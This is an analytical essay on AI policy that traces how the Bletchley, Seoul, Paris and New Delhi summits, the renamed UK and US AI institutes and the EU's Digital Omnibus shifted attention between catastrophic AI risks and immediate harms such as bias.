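Before the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, more than 100 trade unions, charities and researchers told Prime Minister Rishi Sunak that it had shut out the communities and workers whom AI affects most. The signatories of the summit's declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but also wrote that fairness, bias and privacy needed attention. Those problems took up one sentence of the declaration and little of the agenda. The titles of later summits in the series did not include the word "safety".

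The American vice-president, Kamala Harris, made the same argument more prominently in a speech in London on the first day of the summit. She asked whether it was not existential for an old man to lose his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm, and she wanted governments to deal with the full range of risks. That day the White House also announced that ten foundations would put more than $200 million into AI in the public interest. In this case, a summit about catastrophe gave people concerned about present harms an occasion to attract press and money, though the foundations may have already intended to spend the money.

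At the Seoul summit, leaders made innovation and inclusion goals alongside safety, but the companies' promises were still about severe risks. Each company agreed to publish the level of risk at which it would stop developing or releasing a model if it couldn't reduce that risk.

The subject changed at the Paris summit, whose declaration has only a short passage on safety, which praises the two earlier summits and then moves on to the integrity of information. Most of the rest is about sharing AI more fairly, protecting work and limiting AI's energy use, all subjects that critics of the Bletchley summit had wanted covered. This would count as a victory for the AI ethics community if governments' attention simply passed between the two camps.

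At the Paris summit, the American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned Europeans against excessive regulation. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, announced €109 billion of private investment in AI, mostly for data centres, which is more than 250 times the new public-interest foundation's starting money. Both communities lost ground in Paris to people who wanted to build AI faster. The New Delhi declaration continued in that direction, though for a serious reason, since many poorer countries worry more about being left without AI than about either kind of harm.

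The safety work started at Bletchley continued after the summits' titles changed. Bengio's international panel published its scientific report before the Paris summit and a second one before the New Delhi summit. Fewer ministers may have been paying attention, but the experts kept their staff and their task. Summit declarations reflect what governments want to be seen caring about, which they can change more easily than a budget.

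### How bias left the institute's list

The British government refused to sign the declaration in Paris, saying it lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't do enough on the harder questions of national security. Three days later, on 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute.

When Sunak launched the institute in November 2023, his government said it would examine every risk, from social harms such as bias and misinformation to the unlikely but extreme risk of humanity losing control of AI. The later announcement, under Kyle, kept loss of control in the institute's remit but dropped bias. In June 2025 America renamed its own institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, removing "safety" from the title as Britain had.

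This is the best example of an organisation dropping an immediate harm while keeping a long-run one, and people cite it as proof that attention to long-run harms distracts from immediate ones. The timing is evidence against that reading. Bias was on the list in 2023, when ministers talked most about extinction. They removed it in 2025, when governments had largely stopped talking about extinction in public and an American administration hostile to work on bias had just taken office. Kyle's stated reason was a focus on security, and he named freedom of speech along with bias as a subject to avoid. His mention of freedom of speech suggests he wanted to stay out of an argument with Washington, although he never said so.

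Someone who blames the AI safety community could reply that it had taught the government to treat advanced AI as a matter for security agencies, and that work on bias was bound to be dropped before long as a result. That may be true, but the record can't settle it, because we can't observe what would have happened if the British institute had begun as a consumer protection body.

### Europe's ban and Europe's delay

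The European Union's AI Act mainly addressed immediate harm when the European Commission proposed it in 2021. Its longest list of duties applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants, score people for credit or help the police. Their makers must check the training data, keep records, and make sure a person can oversee the system. These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026.

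Six days earlier, on 27 July, an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus came into force. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for systems such as hiring programs, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have safety rules, such as medical devices. It also banned AI apps that undress people in photographs without their consent, and AI systems that make sexual images of children. That ban has applied since 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

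The Commission justified the delay by noting that the bodies writing the technical standards were late, so companies would have had to obey rules without knowing exactly what counted as compliance. Businesses had also lobbied hard. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML, had asked for a two-year pause, mostly citing competitiveness. More than 120 civil society groups opposed the Omnibus as a retreat on fundamental rights.

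The Commission's original proposal of November 2025 didn't include the ban. Legislators added it after people used Elon Musk's chatbot Grok that winter to make large numbers of sexualised images of real women and children, many of which they posted publicly on X.

The same law moved one immediate harm up the agenda and another down, and the two differ in ways unrelated to extinction risk. A victim of a faked nude image knows about it and can show it to a journalist, whereas someone rejected by a hiring program usually gets only a polite email, which is little evidence of harm. Banning undressing apps also costs respectable companies very little, while the high-risk duties would have applied to thousands of them. Legislators who want to be seen acting on AI can do so most easily where the harm is obvious and the industry responsible has little political support.

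A supporter of the distraction hypothesis could point out that the Omnibus didn't postpone the Act's duties for the most powerful general-purpose models. Those duties began in August 2025 and require the models' makers to assess risks that include loss of control. Duties aimed partly at catastrophe therefore apply now, while most of those aimed at discrimination don't. But the rules for powerful models cover only a handful of companies, and a code of practice on how to comply was ready in time. The hiring rules had many more opponents and no finished standards.

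The delay harms people whom biased programs reject in 2027 if the original rules would have worked, which is uncertain. Companies might have fixed their programs, or they might have filled in the required paperwork, with no standard to check it against, and kept rejecting the same people.
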